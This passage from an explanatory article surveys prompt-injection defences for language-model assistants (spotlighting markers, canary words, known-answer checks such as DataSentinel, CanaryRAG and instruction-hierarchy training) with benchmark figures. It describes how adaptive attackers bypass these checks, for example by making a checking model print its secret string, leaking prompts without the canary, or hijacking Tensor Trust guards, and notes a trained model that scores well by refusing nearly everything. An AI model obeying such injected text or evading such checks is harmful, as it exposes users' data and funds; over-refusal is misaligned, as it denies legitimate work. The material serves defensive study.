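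The tests of the two marker-related defences used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to handle simulated office work, messages and travel. They covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The static test used one standard attack text. In the adaptive test, a language model proposed attack texts, received feedback on how the defended assistant had responded, and tried to improve on its best attempts. It could make up to 800 queries per combination and needed only one success.

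In their summary, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The results for individual models are more varied. Each cell gives the static rate first and the adaptive rate second:

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
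| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1% figure comes from MetaSecAlign, where static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time even without spotlighting, so the low rate is mostly due to the model's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack.

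GPT-5 Mini is the exception, since spotlighting cut the adaptive rate from 75% to 47%. It's hard to tell how much of this drop is real, because the search ran only once for each combination and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well.

Spotlighting didn't slow the attacker down much either. Successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 queries with spotlighting and 13 without. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting raised the median from 58 to about 74.

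More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, and they produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. Those totals are not success rates, but the organisers ran one scenario with and without spotlighting on six combinations of model and setting. In four of the six, a higher share of attempts succeeded with spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, while on Grok 4 it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. People of different skill may have attacked each version, so these results are poor evidence that spotlighting does harm, and they give no evidence that it protects dependably.

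Nasr and colleagues don't say that their spotlighting markers were random, and a fresh random marker might have stopped some of the attacks. But neither of the two successful attacks on spotlighting that they print, one against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one against GPT-5 Mini, contains an imitation marker. A secret marker would probably not have stopped either, as we would expect from Willison's objection.

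### Measurements from 2026

Markers look more useful in a benchmark from October 2026, though again only against fixed attacks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted malicious instructions in files, program output and other material that agents read while working on a computer through typed commands. They compared several defences on a set of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there. Averaged over five models, the results were:

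| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| A separate safety classifier (two tested) | 43.8% and 44.0% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 41.9% |
| Delimiters around the outside text, with a short reminder | 25.7% |
| Firm instructions, repeated after each piece of outside text | 14.3% |

The delimiters lowered the success rate for all five models, even though they were not secret. They were fixed labels that named the type of text, such as file content. Each one came with a reminder not to follow instructions in untrusted data, so the test can't separate the effect of the label from that of the reminder. The reminder may well have accounted for much of the drop, since firm instructions lowered the rate further. But in the 2023 tests by Hines and colleagues, instructions alone had hardly any effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The newer models probably follow such instructions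 better.

The delimiters also reduced the share of tasks completed, by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and by 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. The averages are somewhat rough because Nguyen and colleagues tested the delimiters on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) did use unpredictable markers, as one part of a larger defence. It used language models to recognise phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. The attacker controls the whole page and can add text meant for the model. Besides the markers, the defence included stricter instructions, a list of companies' real web addresses and a check on the format of the answer. On 2,000 test pages, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 39.9% to 0.3%, but on Llama 4 Maverick only from 84.7% to 61.7%. Both models had the same protection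 against forged boundaries, so the difference must come from how each model used the defence as a whole.

The most effective texts in this study presented the phishing page as something harmless, such as a training exercise. A marker offers little protection against that, because the model can correctly treat the claim as part of the page and still believe it. Similarly, the email assistant can treat a false invoice as mail and still report that the office owes the money.

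Some researchers are abandoning secret strings. *LTBD* (2026) marks the boundary with four trained vectors, which an attacker can't produce by typing.

### What a fresh marker still does

Defenders of markers can reply that a marker was never supposed to stop every injection, and that it works well at keeping attackers from faking the boundary. If the application chooses a new string for every call to the model, an attacker has to write the email before the string exists. The random delimiter in GitHub Actions works for the same reason. Even if the model prints the marker in its reply, the attacker learns it too late to use it in that email. Hines and colleagues tell developers to assume that the whole system prompt will leak, and argue that a leaked marker doesn't matter if the application is unlikely to use it again.

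A long, fresh marker makes the guessing term in the sum of the five chances negligible and removes the risk from leaks. It does little to reduce the chance that the attacker succeeds without the marker or that the model misreads the boundary. Those two chances are the ones that matter against adaptive attacks, which succeeded in 99% of scenarios against spotlighting on three of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

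The reply is stronger for crude attacks. The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that delimiters and reminders can block many attacks that aren't adapted to their target, such as the same malicious email sent to thousands of companies. However, the effect on static attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro was small, which is a reason to test the particular model before relying on these defenses.

An outsider also gets much less feedback than the attackers in the adaptive tests, who could see how the assistant responded. This makes an attack harder, but the outsider can practise on a similar assistant set up with the same model and invented markers. A text that works there without imitating the marker may well work on the accounts office's assistant too, because it doesn't depend on the real string. In the LLMail-Inject contest, people who never saw the assistant's replies still got thousands of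 prompts past its defences.

Microsoft described its use of spotlighting in July 2025. The delimiting version uses a randomised marker, and Microsoft says the method lowers the likelihood of an attack but does not guarantee that it will fail. The company therefore designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and limits the damage with permissions, blocks on known ways of leaking data and requests for the user's consent. It compares this approach to stack canaries, which are meant to keep programming errors from becoming working attacks.

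### Keeping one marker for a whole session

The argument about leaks holds only if the application changes the marker. On a long task, the application calls the model again after each step, so changing the marker "for each request" could mean using the same one for 50 calls.

If the marker leaks to an outsider at the third call, perhaps in an automatic reply, the outsider can put an exact copy of the boundary in a new email or on a web page that the assistant has yet to read. An employee who wants to misuse the assistant can get the marker more easily, because it may appear on the screen while the session is still open. If each call has a 0.1% chance of leaking the marker, the chance of at least one leak over 50 calls is about 5%. The servers that reused a stack canary after each crash had a similar weakness.

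Reusing a marker across calls is harmless if the application collects all the outside text before the first call, because nobody can add a forged boundary afterwards. Text that arrives later could contain one, so the application has to choose a new marker after the newest untrusted text arrives and put it around the older text as well. If it leaves the old markers in place and tells the model to respect them all, an attacker can still use one that has leaked.

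Changing the marker in the system prompt invalidates the cache for the rest of the context, so the model has to process that text again. On a long task, this takes more time and money. A developer can avoid some of this by keeping the same marker between calls when no new outside text has arrived.

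## Canary words and known-answer checks

The accounts office's canary word sets off an alarm when it appears in a reply, whereas a known-answer check sets one off when an expected string is missing. Before the assistant reads an email, the application gives a model an instruction to repeat a random string, followed by the email. If the model's reply doesn't contain the string, the application assumes that something in the email kept the model from following the instruction, and treats the email as an attack.

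An attacker can get past a canary word by keeping it out of the model's reply, but getting past a known-answer check means making the reply include a string the attacker has never seen, which sounds much harder. If the model simply malfunctions and produces gibberish, with no attack involved, the reply passes the canary filter but fails the known-answer check.

### How Rebuff and Vigil use canary words

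Rebuff and Vigil are open-source tools for detecting prompt injection, and both can add a canary word to a developer's prompt. According to *Rebuff*, an introduction to the tool by the makers of the LangChain framework, Rebuff puts the word in front of the prompt and then searches the reply for it.

The canary is one of four layers in Rebuff. The other three examine the incoming message, using simple rules, a second language model and a database of earlier attacks. When the canary appears in a reply, Rebuff can add the message that caused the leak to that database to help it recognise similar messages later, so an alarm can be useful even if it comes too late for that reply. Rebuff's own page describes it as a prototype that cannot provide complete protection, and AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists it as archived since May 2025.

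Vigil creates a new canary for each conversation, by default 16 hexadecimal digits between fixed punctuation marks. Rebuff's canary has eight digits. Even eight digits allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so a 3,000-character reply has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right one by accident. If the canary appears in a reply, the model almost certainly copied it from its context, although it might do so by mistake, without an attack.

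The absence of the word is much weaker evidence. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes the same imbalance in another use of canaries, in which researchers plant unique values on web pages to find out which scrapers supply which chatbots. A larger set of possible values makes a chance match less likely, but a chatbot may have received a page and still answer without mentioning the planted value.

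### Eleven thousand leaks

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) measured how often the canaries in Rebuff and Vigil trigger. Gakh and Bahsi used GPT-3.5-turbo to build an assistant that answers questions about documents, then wrote messages that made it reveal its system prompt. They kept only messages that worked reliably, 1,000 in each of 11 classes, so a good canary should have triggered nearly every time.

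| Canary | Share of leaks detected, by class |
|---|---|
| Vigil, default | 0% in every class |
| Vigil, with the word moved inside the system prompt | 0% in every class |
| Rebuff, default | 0% to 1% |
| Rebuff, with an added line explaining the word to the model | 41% to 94% |

In the default versions, the model revealed the system prompt without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model did not treat the random string as part of its instructions, and so omitted it when asked for them. After trying some prompts by hand, they concluded that the model treated Vigil's punctuation as comment markers, which programmers put around notes that a computer should skip. They inferred this from the model's replies and did not examine its internal workings.

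A model can leak its prompt without the canary word, even when the attacker doesn't know canaries exist, because nothing forces it to copy the prompt in order or in full. A stack canary doesn't have this problem, since an ordinary overflow has to overwrite it to reach the return address.

Gakh and Bahsi added a line telling the model that the word was a secret, to be included only if somebody asked for it or for the system instructions. The canary then detected an average of 72% of leaks across the 11 classes. Detection was highest for a class that combined two techniques and lowest, at 41%, for the plainest requests for the prompt, which take the least skill.

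A canary word, unlike an access code, is worth nothing to the person who learns it, so it is reasonable to tell a model to reveal the word under attack. The accounts office's system prompt instead tells the assistant never to repeat the word, an instruction the assistant could obey while revealing all the text around it. Gakh and Bahsi didn't test this wording, but their results are a good reason to avoid it.

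The paper doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for the improved canary, but the rate can't have been higher than 1.6%. One of the paper's combined detectors, which raised an alarm whenever the canary did and in some other cases, flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless messages.

### Altered copies

An exact search misses a canary word that the model has reversed, spelled out or encoded. Gakh and Bahsi considered searching replies for the system prompt itself, which would catch leaks that omit the canary word but would take more computation. This search has the same weakness, because the developer would have to anticipate every way the model could alter the text.

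A looser search helps a little. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark whose files contain a canary string to reveal whether a model has trained on them, first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the text and scores each stretch:

> similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer string)

If a model gets one character of a 16-character word wrong, the similarity score is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would catch it. A reversed or encoded word would usually score far lower. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these, but it would also flag ordinary text more often.

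Sometimes the developer can search the model's replies for the secret itself instead of a canary placed near it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared defences against an attacker that learned from each round of replies. Defences that relied on the model, including security instructions and delimiters, ended in complete or nearly complete disclosure of the secret. A program that scanned replies for the secret let none of it through in 15,000 attacks. The accounts office should therefore have its filter look for the access code as well as the canary word. The filter still has to recognise the code if the model alters it.

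### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo is now a very old model. When Gakh and Bahsi sent the same 11,000 messages to two newer models, about 2% extracted the prompt from GPT-4o and 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't measure the canaries on those two models, which are also out of date, so the 41% to 94% range from GPT-3.5-turbo may not hold for current systems. A newer model might be better at following the line that explains the word, but it might also be better at leaving the word out when an attacker asks it to.

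Direct tests of the simple canary word on newer models seem to be scarce. Yang and colleagues chose PromptKeeper as their one representative of defences that inspect a model's output. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) does test searching replies for a canary, alongside probes of the model's internal activations, which can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. The most informative recent results come from CanaryRAG, which combines a canary with a form of known-answer check.

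### What a silent canary means

Suppose that a share *L* of conversations leak the system prompt, that the canary detects a share *d* of those leaks, and that it never gives a false alarm. When it stays silent, the remaining chance of a leak is:

> P(leak | silence) = *L*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Ld*)

The table uses a made-up leak rate of 5%, or 50 leaks in 1,000 conversations, with the detection rates from Gakh and Bahsi's tests:

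| Detection rate | Leaks detected | Leaks missed | Chance of a leak when the canary is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Vigil) | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 41% (improved Rebuff, worst class) | 20.5 | 29.5 | 3.0% |
| 72% (improved Rebuff, average) | 36 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 94% (improved Rebuff, best class) | 47 | 3 | 0.3% |

At a detection rate of zero, the absence of alarms is no evidence that nothing leaked. A developer who installed the default version and saw no alarms for a year could not tell from this whether the application had leaked. At 94%, the absence of alarms is fairly good evidence, but only if attackers keep using the kinds of message that the canary detects well. An attacker who knows about the canary can look for a kind that it misses.

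Attackers can also try again. If the application only blocks each reply that contains the canary word and lets the conversation continue, an attacker who causes ten leaks has a 46% chance of getting at least one past a canary that detects 94% of leaks, since 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46. If somebody investigates the first alarm, even a canary that detects only 41% of leaks is useful, because the chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

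Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. In the second case, this makes the canary look more effective than it is, because an attacker who finds a message that works without triggering the alarm will probably reuse it. An alarm may also come too late. If the access code leaked in the second conversation and the canary triggered an alarm in the fifth, blocking the fifth reply achieves little. After any alarm, the developer should assume that everything permanent in the context has leaked, and change the code.

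The table leaves out attacks that cause no leak, such as an email that persuades the assistant to pay a false invoice. Known-answer checks are supposed to detect this kind of attack.

### Checking text with a known answer

Yohei Nakajima proposed known-answer detection in a post in 2022. The usual version tells a model to repeat a random seven-character string once and to ignore the text that follows. The suspect text comes next. Let *k* be the string, *s*(*k*) the instruction to repeat it, *x* the suspect text and *g* the model that does the checking, and let ‖ mean that one text follows another. The rule is:

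> if *g*(*s*(*k*) ‖ *x*) contains *k*, treat *x* as clean; otherwise, treat *x* as contaminated

The check relies on the weakness it guards against, which is the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. A model with this weakness will follow the attacker's instruction instead of repeating the string, and the missing string reveals the attack. The application can use one model for checking and another for the real work, so the working model never sees an email that fails the check.

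Seven random capital letters allow about eight billion strings, so guessing *k* is impractical. The attacker would need a single email that makes the checking model print *k* and also makes the working model carry out the attack.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that the simple form of the check wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks designed to take over the working model. The paper attributes these errors to using a model that hadn't been trained for the job and to a design that didn't account for attackers who know about the check.

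### Training a model to be easier to fool

DataSentinel improves on the basic known-answer check by training the checking model to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. The model is told to repeat a secret string, and the more readily it follows an instruction in the text it checks instead, the more reliably it fails to repeat the string when an attack is present. The training also has to teach the model to keep repeating the string when the text is clean.

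Liu and colleagues set this up as a game between an attacker and the checking model. In each round, a simulated attacker searches for text with two effects, making the checking model print the string and making the working model do the attacker's task. The researchers then update the checking model to reduce this quantity:

> −(average error in repeating *k* on contaminated text) + β × (average error in repeating *k* on clean text)

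Because of the minus sign, training rewards mistakes on contaminated text. The number β sets how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed attack, and both error rates stayed low over a wide range of β. Three rounds of training were enough. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost $0.90. Each check took 1.6 seconds, while the working model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

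Across nine existing attacks and seven kinds of task, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks, with no misses for several of them. Liu and colleagues also designed three attacks using knowledge of the check. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these, except in one situation where it missed 87%. In that situation, the user and the attacker both wanted the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, but the attacker wanted a different answer. Such an attack needs only misleading content, so it contains no new instruction for the checking model to obey.

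This exception matters for the accounts office because somebody who sends a false invoice wants the assistant to treat it like a genuine one. False alarms could also be a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, which are common in office mail. They measured false alarms on material such as text messages, short reviews and news sentences, which contain few requests, so the rate for an inbox could be much higher than 1%.

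### The secret and the suspect text share a context

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the string, and compared this with the standard assumption in cryptography that an attacker doesn't have the secret key. But a cryptographic program doesn't take instructions from the message it is checking. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that this difference ruins the design. The string is in the same context as the email, and the check depends on the model following instructions in emails, so an attacker who doesn't know the string can still write an email that gets the model to print it.

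They divide the chance of missing an attack into two parts:

> chance of a miss = ε₁ + ε₂

The first, ε₁, is the chance that the model ignores the attacker's text and repeats the string as the application told it to. Any detector makes mistakes like this. The second, ε₂, is the chance that the model prints the string because it follows the attacker's text. If the attacker didn't plan for the check, ε₂ is practically zero, because nothing in the email would lead the model to the right seven characters. It becomes the chance that the model obeys the email when the attack is designed around the check.

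DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the model more obedient to suspect text, which also raises ε₂. The model could be trained on examples of the new attack as well, but it would then have to follow instructions in emails in general while refusing those that lead it to output the string. Choudhary and colleagues point out that an attacker can phrase such an instruction in practically unlimited ways.

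Their experiments support the argument. In tests with 500 random strings, the trained model followed the attacker's instruction to print the string 94.8% of the time. DataSentinel detected as few as 1.5% of full attacks, in which the working model also had to carry out the attacker's task. Its detection rate was below 13% for six of the seven kinds of attacker task, and 53.5% for summarisation, the task used in its training. The attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, and the working models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

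They also compared DataSentinel with the same model, Mistral-7B, before its training:

| | Before training | After training (DataSentinel) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 79% to 100% | 0% to 1% |
| Known attack missed | 0.8% to 8.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive attack missed | 4.5% to 11.7% | 46.5% to 98.7% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude from this that the training made the check less robust. That is true of the bottom row, but the untrained model was not a useful detector to begin with. On average it flagged 88% of clean texts and 92% of texts containing the adaptive attack, so its flags barely distinguished the two. The trained model detects attacks very well unless the attacker knows about the check, in which case it does very badly.

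The formula for the silent canary also applies to a passed check. If 5% of emails contained the adaptive attack and the check detected 1.5% of those attacks with no false alarms, an email that passed would still have a 4.9% chance of containing the attack.

In terms of the five premises, the model is a confused deputy, because it holds the string and has used it on the attacker's behalf. The attacker has neither guessed nor stolen the string, so a longer string or a new one for every email wouldn't help.

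Choudhary and colleagues expect that attackers could get past the check without knowing its wording, because repeating a fixed string is recognisably different from summarising an email, and better models are better at acting on such differences. They suggest no longer requiring the checking model to follow suspect instructions, and studying which parts of the input influence its answer.

Other researchers have accepted the criticism. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the shared context a structural vulnerability. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) calls known-answer checks particularly fragile and adds that trained detectors like DataSentinel perform worse on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data.

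Nayan and colleagues describe a variant called Proxy Barrier, which asks a separate model to reproduce the user's message and blocks the message if the model fails. It has no secret to steal, because the known answer is the message itself, which the attacker wrote. But it still judges the message only by what a model outputs after reading it, so in principle it has the same weakness.

### Results against persistent attackers

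Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive tests also defeated spotlighting, tested two defences that rely on the attacker not knowing something. They got past DataSentinel, one of the two, in every case, and made the working model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The second defence, MELON, runs the assistant once on the user's request and once on a harmless substitute request to summarise the same tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, such as a payment, the tool results probably caused it, not the user's request. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the substitute request, which is the secret here instead of a hidden string. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

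The gap between those two figures roughly shows how much secrecy helped MELON. Secrecy stopped about one attack in five that would otherwise have succeeded, and three-quarters of attacks didn't need the information.

### CanaryRAG combines both alarms

Many companies connect a model to a private collection of documents. When a user asks a question, the application finds relevant passages and puts them into the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A user who asks enough well-chosen questions may be able to copy most of the collection. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a defence against such copying inspired by stack canaries.

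CanaryRAG inserts random strings, called canaries, into the retrieved passages, by default at the start of sentences. It then runs two requests in parallel. The first answers the user's question, and any canary in the answer suggests copying from the passages. The second gives a small model the user's question and an instruction to reproduce one of the passages. Its output should contain nearly all of that passage's canaries, and missing ones suggest that something in the question is suppressing or disguising them. CanaryRAG releases the answer in pieces and checks across their boundaries in case a canary is split between two pieces.

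On a medical assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, the second request made little difference against ordinary attacks and a great deal against adaptive ones:

| Attack | Detected by the first request alone | Detected with both requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, suppressing the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Adaptive, disguising the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The first request alone did far better than the default canaries in Vigil and Rebuff. The placement probably explains part of this. A single word in front of a prompt is easy to leave out, whereas copying a passage sentence by sentence also copies the canaries between the sentences. When Xie and colleagues put the canaries only between passages, detection of adaptive attacks fell from 94.1% to 88.4%.

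CanaryRAG was tested against attackers who could make up to 1,500 attempts without being blocked. In the medical collection, one attack recovered 97.4% of the passages without a defence and 1.6% with CanaryRAG. The highest recovery rate with CanaryRAG in any collection was 8.8%, compared with 49.6% without it. CanaryRAG's second request runs in parallel, so it hardly delayed the answers, but it raised the total computation to about 1.9 times the original amount.

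CanaryRAG wrongly flagged between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless questions. Because most questions are harmless, even this low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one question in 1,000 were an attack, a 94.1% detection rate and a 0.15% false alarm rate would mean that only about 39% of alarms were real. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a certain number of questions. For example, blocking anyone who caused three alarms in 100 questions would block about one harmless user in 2,000 over that period, provided that false alarms are independent. They may not be, since someone whose work often involves quoting documents could set off the alarm repeatedly.

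Xie and colleagues say their canaries don't have to be secret, and they allow for attackers who know the strings. The strings are random only so that they won't turn up in normal answers. CanaryRAG relies instead on how two models behave. Its second request puts the canaries and the user's text into one context, as a known-answer check does. An attacker would need text that keeps the canaries out of the first output but not the second. The adaptive attacks in the table rarely managed this, but Xie and colleagues designed those attacks themselves and tested them on only one assistant with a small model. DataSentinel also did well against adaptive attacks designed by its own developers.

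The results wouldn't carry over to every secret. CanaryRAG is designed to prevent large-scale copying, and Xie and colleagues argue that a paraphrase is of little use to someone who wants to rebuild a collection of documents. But a paraphrase of a hidden rule can reveal the rule without triggering a canary.

### Where the alarms are still useful

A canary word is well suited to detecting accidental leaks. A fault in the application might send the whole context to the user, or a model might recite its instructions in the middle of an answer. Nobody is trying to hide the word in these cases, so an exact search can find it, and the search takes very little computation. Investigators can also put canaries in text that an AI agent will read, so that they can later trace the agent to its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly concludes that plain-text canaries are sufficient for this purpose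 if the owner doesn't filter what the agent reads.

When owners in that study filtered specifically for the canaries, their agents' success rate on security exercises fell from 46% to 9%, because the filter also removed information the agents needed. Somebody who avoids the accounts office's canary word loses nothing comparable, since the word is useless to them.

Known-answer checks, like markers, can help against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors in general can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Whether the check is useful to the accounts office depends mostly on how often it raises false alarms. If it flags every supplier who writes "please pay by Friday", staff will soon ignore it.

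With either check, the application can act on an alarm, but it shouldn't loosen its safeguards when there is no alarm. An email that passes a known-answer check is still untrusted text, so the assistant needs the same limits on payments as before.

Developers can also easily test whether a canary works at all. With any instructions against revealing the system prompt switched off, they can ask their own assistant for the prompt in a few ordinary ways and see whether the canary word appears with the rest. A few such requests would have exposed the problem with Vigil's default setting. The test is worth repeating whenever the model or the prompt changes, since one added line raised detection in Gakh and Bahsi's experiment from almost nothing to 72%.

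## Access codes and hidden rules that the model enforces

The access code is supposed to stop a payment before it happens, whereas a canary word can only reveal that something has gone wrong. In the accounts office, the same model both keeps the code and checks it. Thousands of people have attacked this arrangement as a game, which has produced a large record of how it fails.

### A bank with a language model as its guard

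Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built *Tensor Trust*, an online game in which each player owns a virtual bank account. The player protects it with an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction. The game puts the code between the two instructions, sends everything to a model, and accepts the defence only if the model replies "access granted". Attackers see neither the instructions nor the code. They submit their own text, which the game sends in place of the code. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes a share of the money.

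Attackers won in two ways. In an extraction, the model revealed enough of its instructions for the attacker to work out the code and enter it. This violates the assumption that the secret stays unknown while it is valid. In a hijacking, the model granted access to someone who never gave the code, which violates the assumption that nobody can perform the protected action without the secret. Changing the code locks out an attacker who extracted the old one, but it doesn't prevent hijacking.

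A model could reveal the code without printing it, partly because players often chose ordinary words. One model generated an instruction for an attacker to name the losing finalist of the 2018 World Cup, and the code was "Croatia". Another translated its instructions, including the code "ontology", into German, and the code was still easy to recognise.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the game's full record from June 2023 to February 2024. Of 415,644 attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded. The paper also examines about 246,000 cases in which a player received a particular attack text for the first time, excluding very short texts and any that contained the player's code. In about 5.6% of these cases the text made the model grant access directly (hijacking), roughly twice the 2.9% in which it made the model reveal the code (leaking).

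In another 3.9% of cases, the model began with "access granted" but added other words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. A research assistant who read 104 of these replies, without knowing how the game had scored them, judged that 69% granted access. An ordinary program made the final comparison, and its strictness protected many players whose model had already granted access.

A leaked code opens only one account, but a text that makes a model ignore its rule may work on accounts with different codes. Players could read the attacks made against them. Within a week, they had used 10.0% of the successful ones against other players, compared with 0.03% of similar texts that they hadn't received. Someone could therefore attack the accounts office with a text first used against another company's assistant.

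### Refusing attackers without refusing everybody

Toyer and colleagues turned the game into two benchmarks, one with 775 hijackings and one with 569 extractions. They chose attacks that had fooled at least two of three reference models, so the scores don't describe typical attacks. They also measured how often each model accepted the right code:

| Model | Hijackings withstood | Right code accepted | Extractions withstood | Right code accepted |
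|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |

These models are long out of date, but the columns for the right code still matter for interpreting newer results. Llama 2 7B withstood two-thirds of the hijackings, more than Claude 2, but it performed poorly as an access check because it also refused about four in five people who had the right code. In the game itself, players who had extracted a code sometimes had to enter it several times because the model's answers varied slightly.

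### Ranking instructions by source

The game put the opening instruction in a system message and the attack in a user message. Toyer and colleagues found that other arrangements of these roles made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers have since trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. In this ranking, system messages come from the model's provider, so what the accounts office writes counts as developer text.

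Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies and *C*ᵢ the set of replies that the instructions from source *i* allow. Starting with the highest rank, the model should update the set of acceptable replies like this:

> *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have a reply in common; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer forbids payment without the code. The model should still write a summary in French if an employee asks for one, because the rule allows it. But if the employee demands a payment without giving the code, the model can't follow both instructions and should ignore the demand.

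The instruction hierarchy doesn't protect against a leaked code. An employee who types a stolen code has met the developer's condition, so the employee's request doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions, and even a perfectly obedient model will make the payment.

The model must also learn to recognise where text came from and when two instructions conflict. Early versions did this badly. *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (Willison, 2024) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who found that the training had little effect on common attacks and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary".

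### How much training helps

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the Tensor Trust benchmarks. Before they trained it, the model withstood 25.8% of hijacking attempts and 16.7% of extraction attempts.

They gave the model new tokens to mark five ranks of text, and added a trained vector to each token to indicate its rank. They then showed it pairs of replies to conflicting instructions and trained it to prefer the reply that followed the higher rank. One variant weighted conflicts more heavily when the ranks were further apart and when the threatened instruction ranked higher. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, whose harmless prompts look dangerous at first glance:

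| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Hijackings withstood | Extractions withstood | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| Trained on pairs, equal weights | 91.8% | 89.5% | 41.2% |
| Trained on pairs, weighted by both factors | 85.4% | 78.1% | 55.6% |
| Trained on pairs, without the rank vectors | 98.1% | 95.8% | 26.5% |

The version with the best security scores got them by refusing almost everything. Bolliger and Jäger exclude it from their comparison of genuine defences, and point out that every prompt in their Tensor Trust test is an attack, so a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. Unlike Toyer and colleagues, they didn't report how often their models accepted the right code. A developer would have to check this before using such a model to guard payments.

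Of the original model's 1,051 failures, 952 involved the words "access granted" and only 88 were classed as leaks of the code. The figure of 88 is probably too low, because a model that recites its rule will usually include the words "access granted". Even so, the failures fit what happened in the game, where attackers often didn't need the code.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks that pair a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. Another model writes these messages, tests them on the model in training and revises them. An ordinary program grades the replies. In some tasks the password isn't confidential and refusing to reveal it counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing whenever the word "password" appears.

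They tested the result on Tensor Trust and on passwords from Gandalf, a game by the company Lakera in which players try to extract a secret from a model:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, password in the system message | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, password in the developer message | 98% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, defence in the system message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, defence in the developer message | 76% | 91% |
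| Tensor Trust, changed so that the request is allowed | 91% | 90% |

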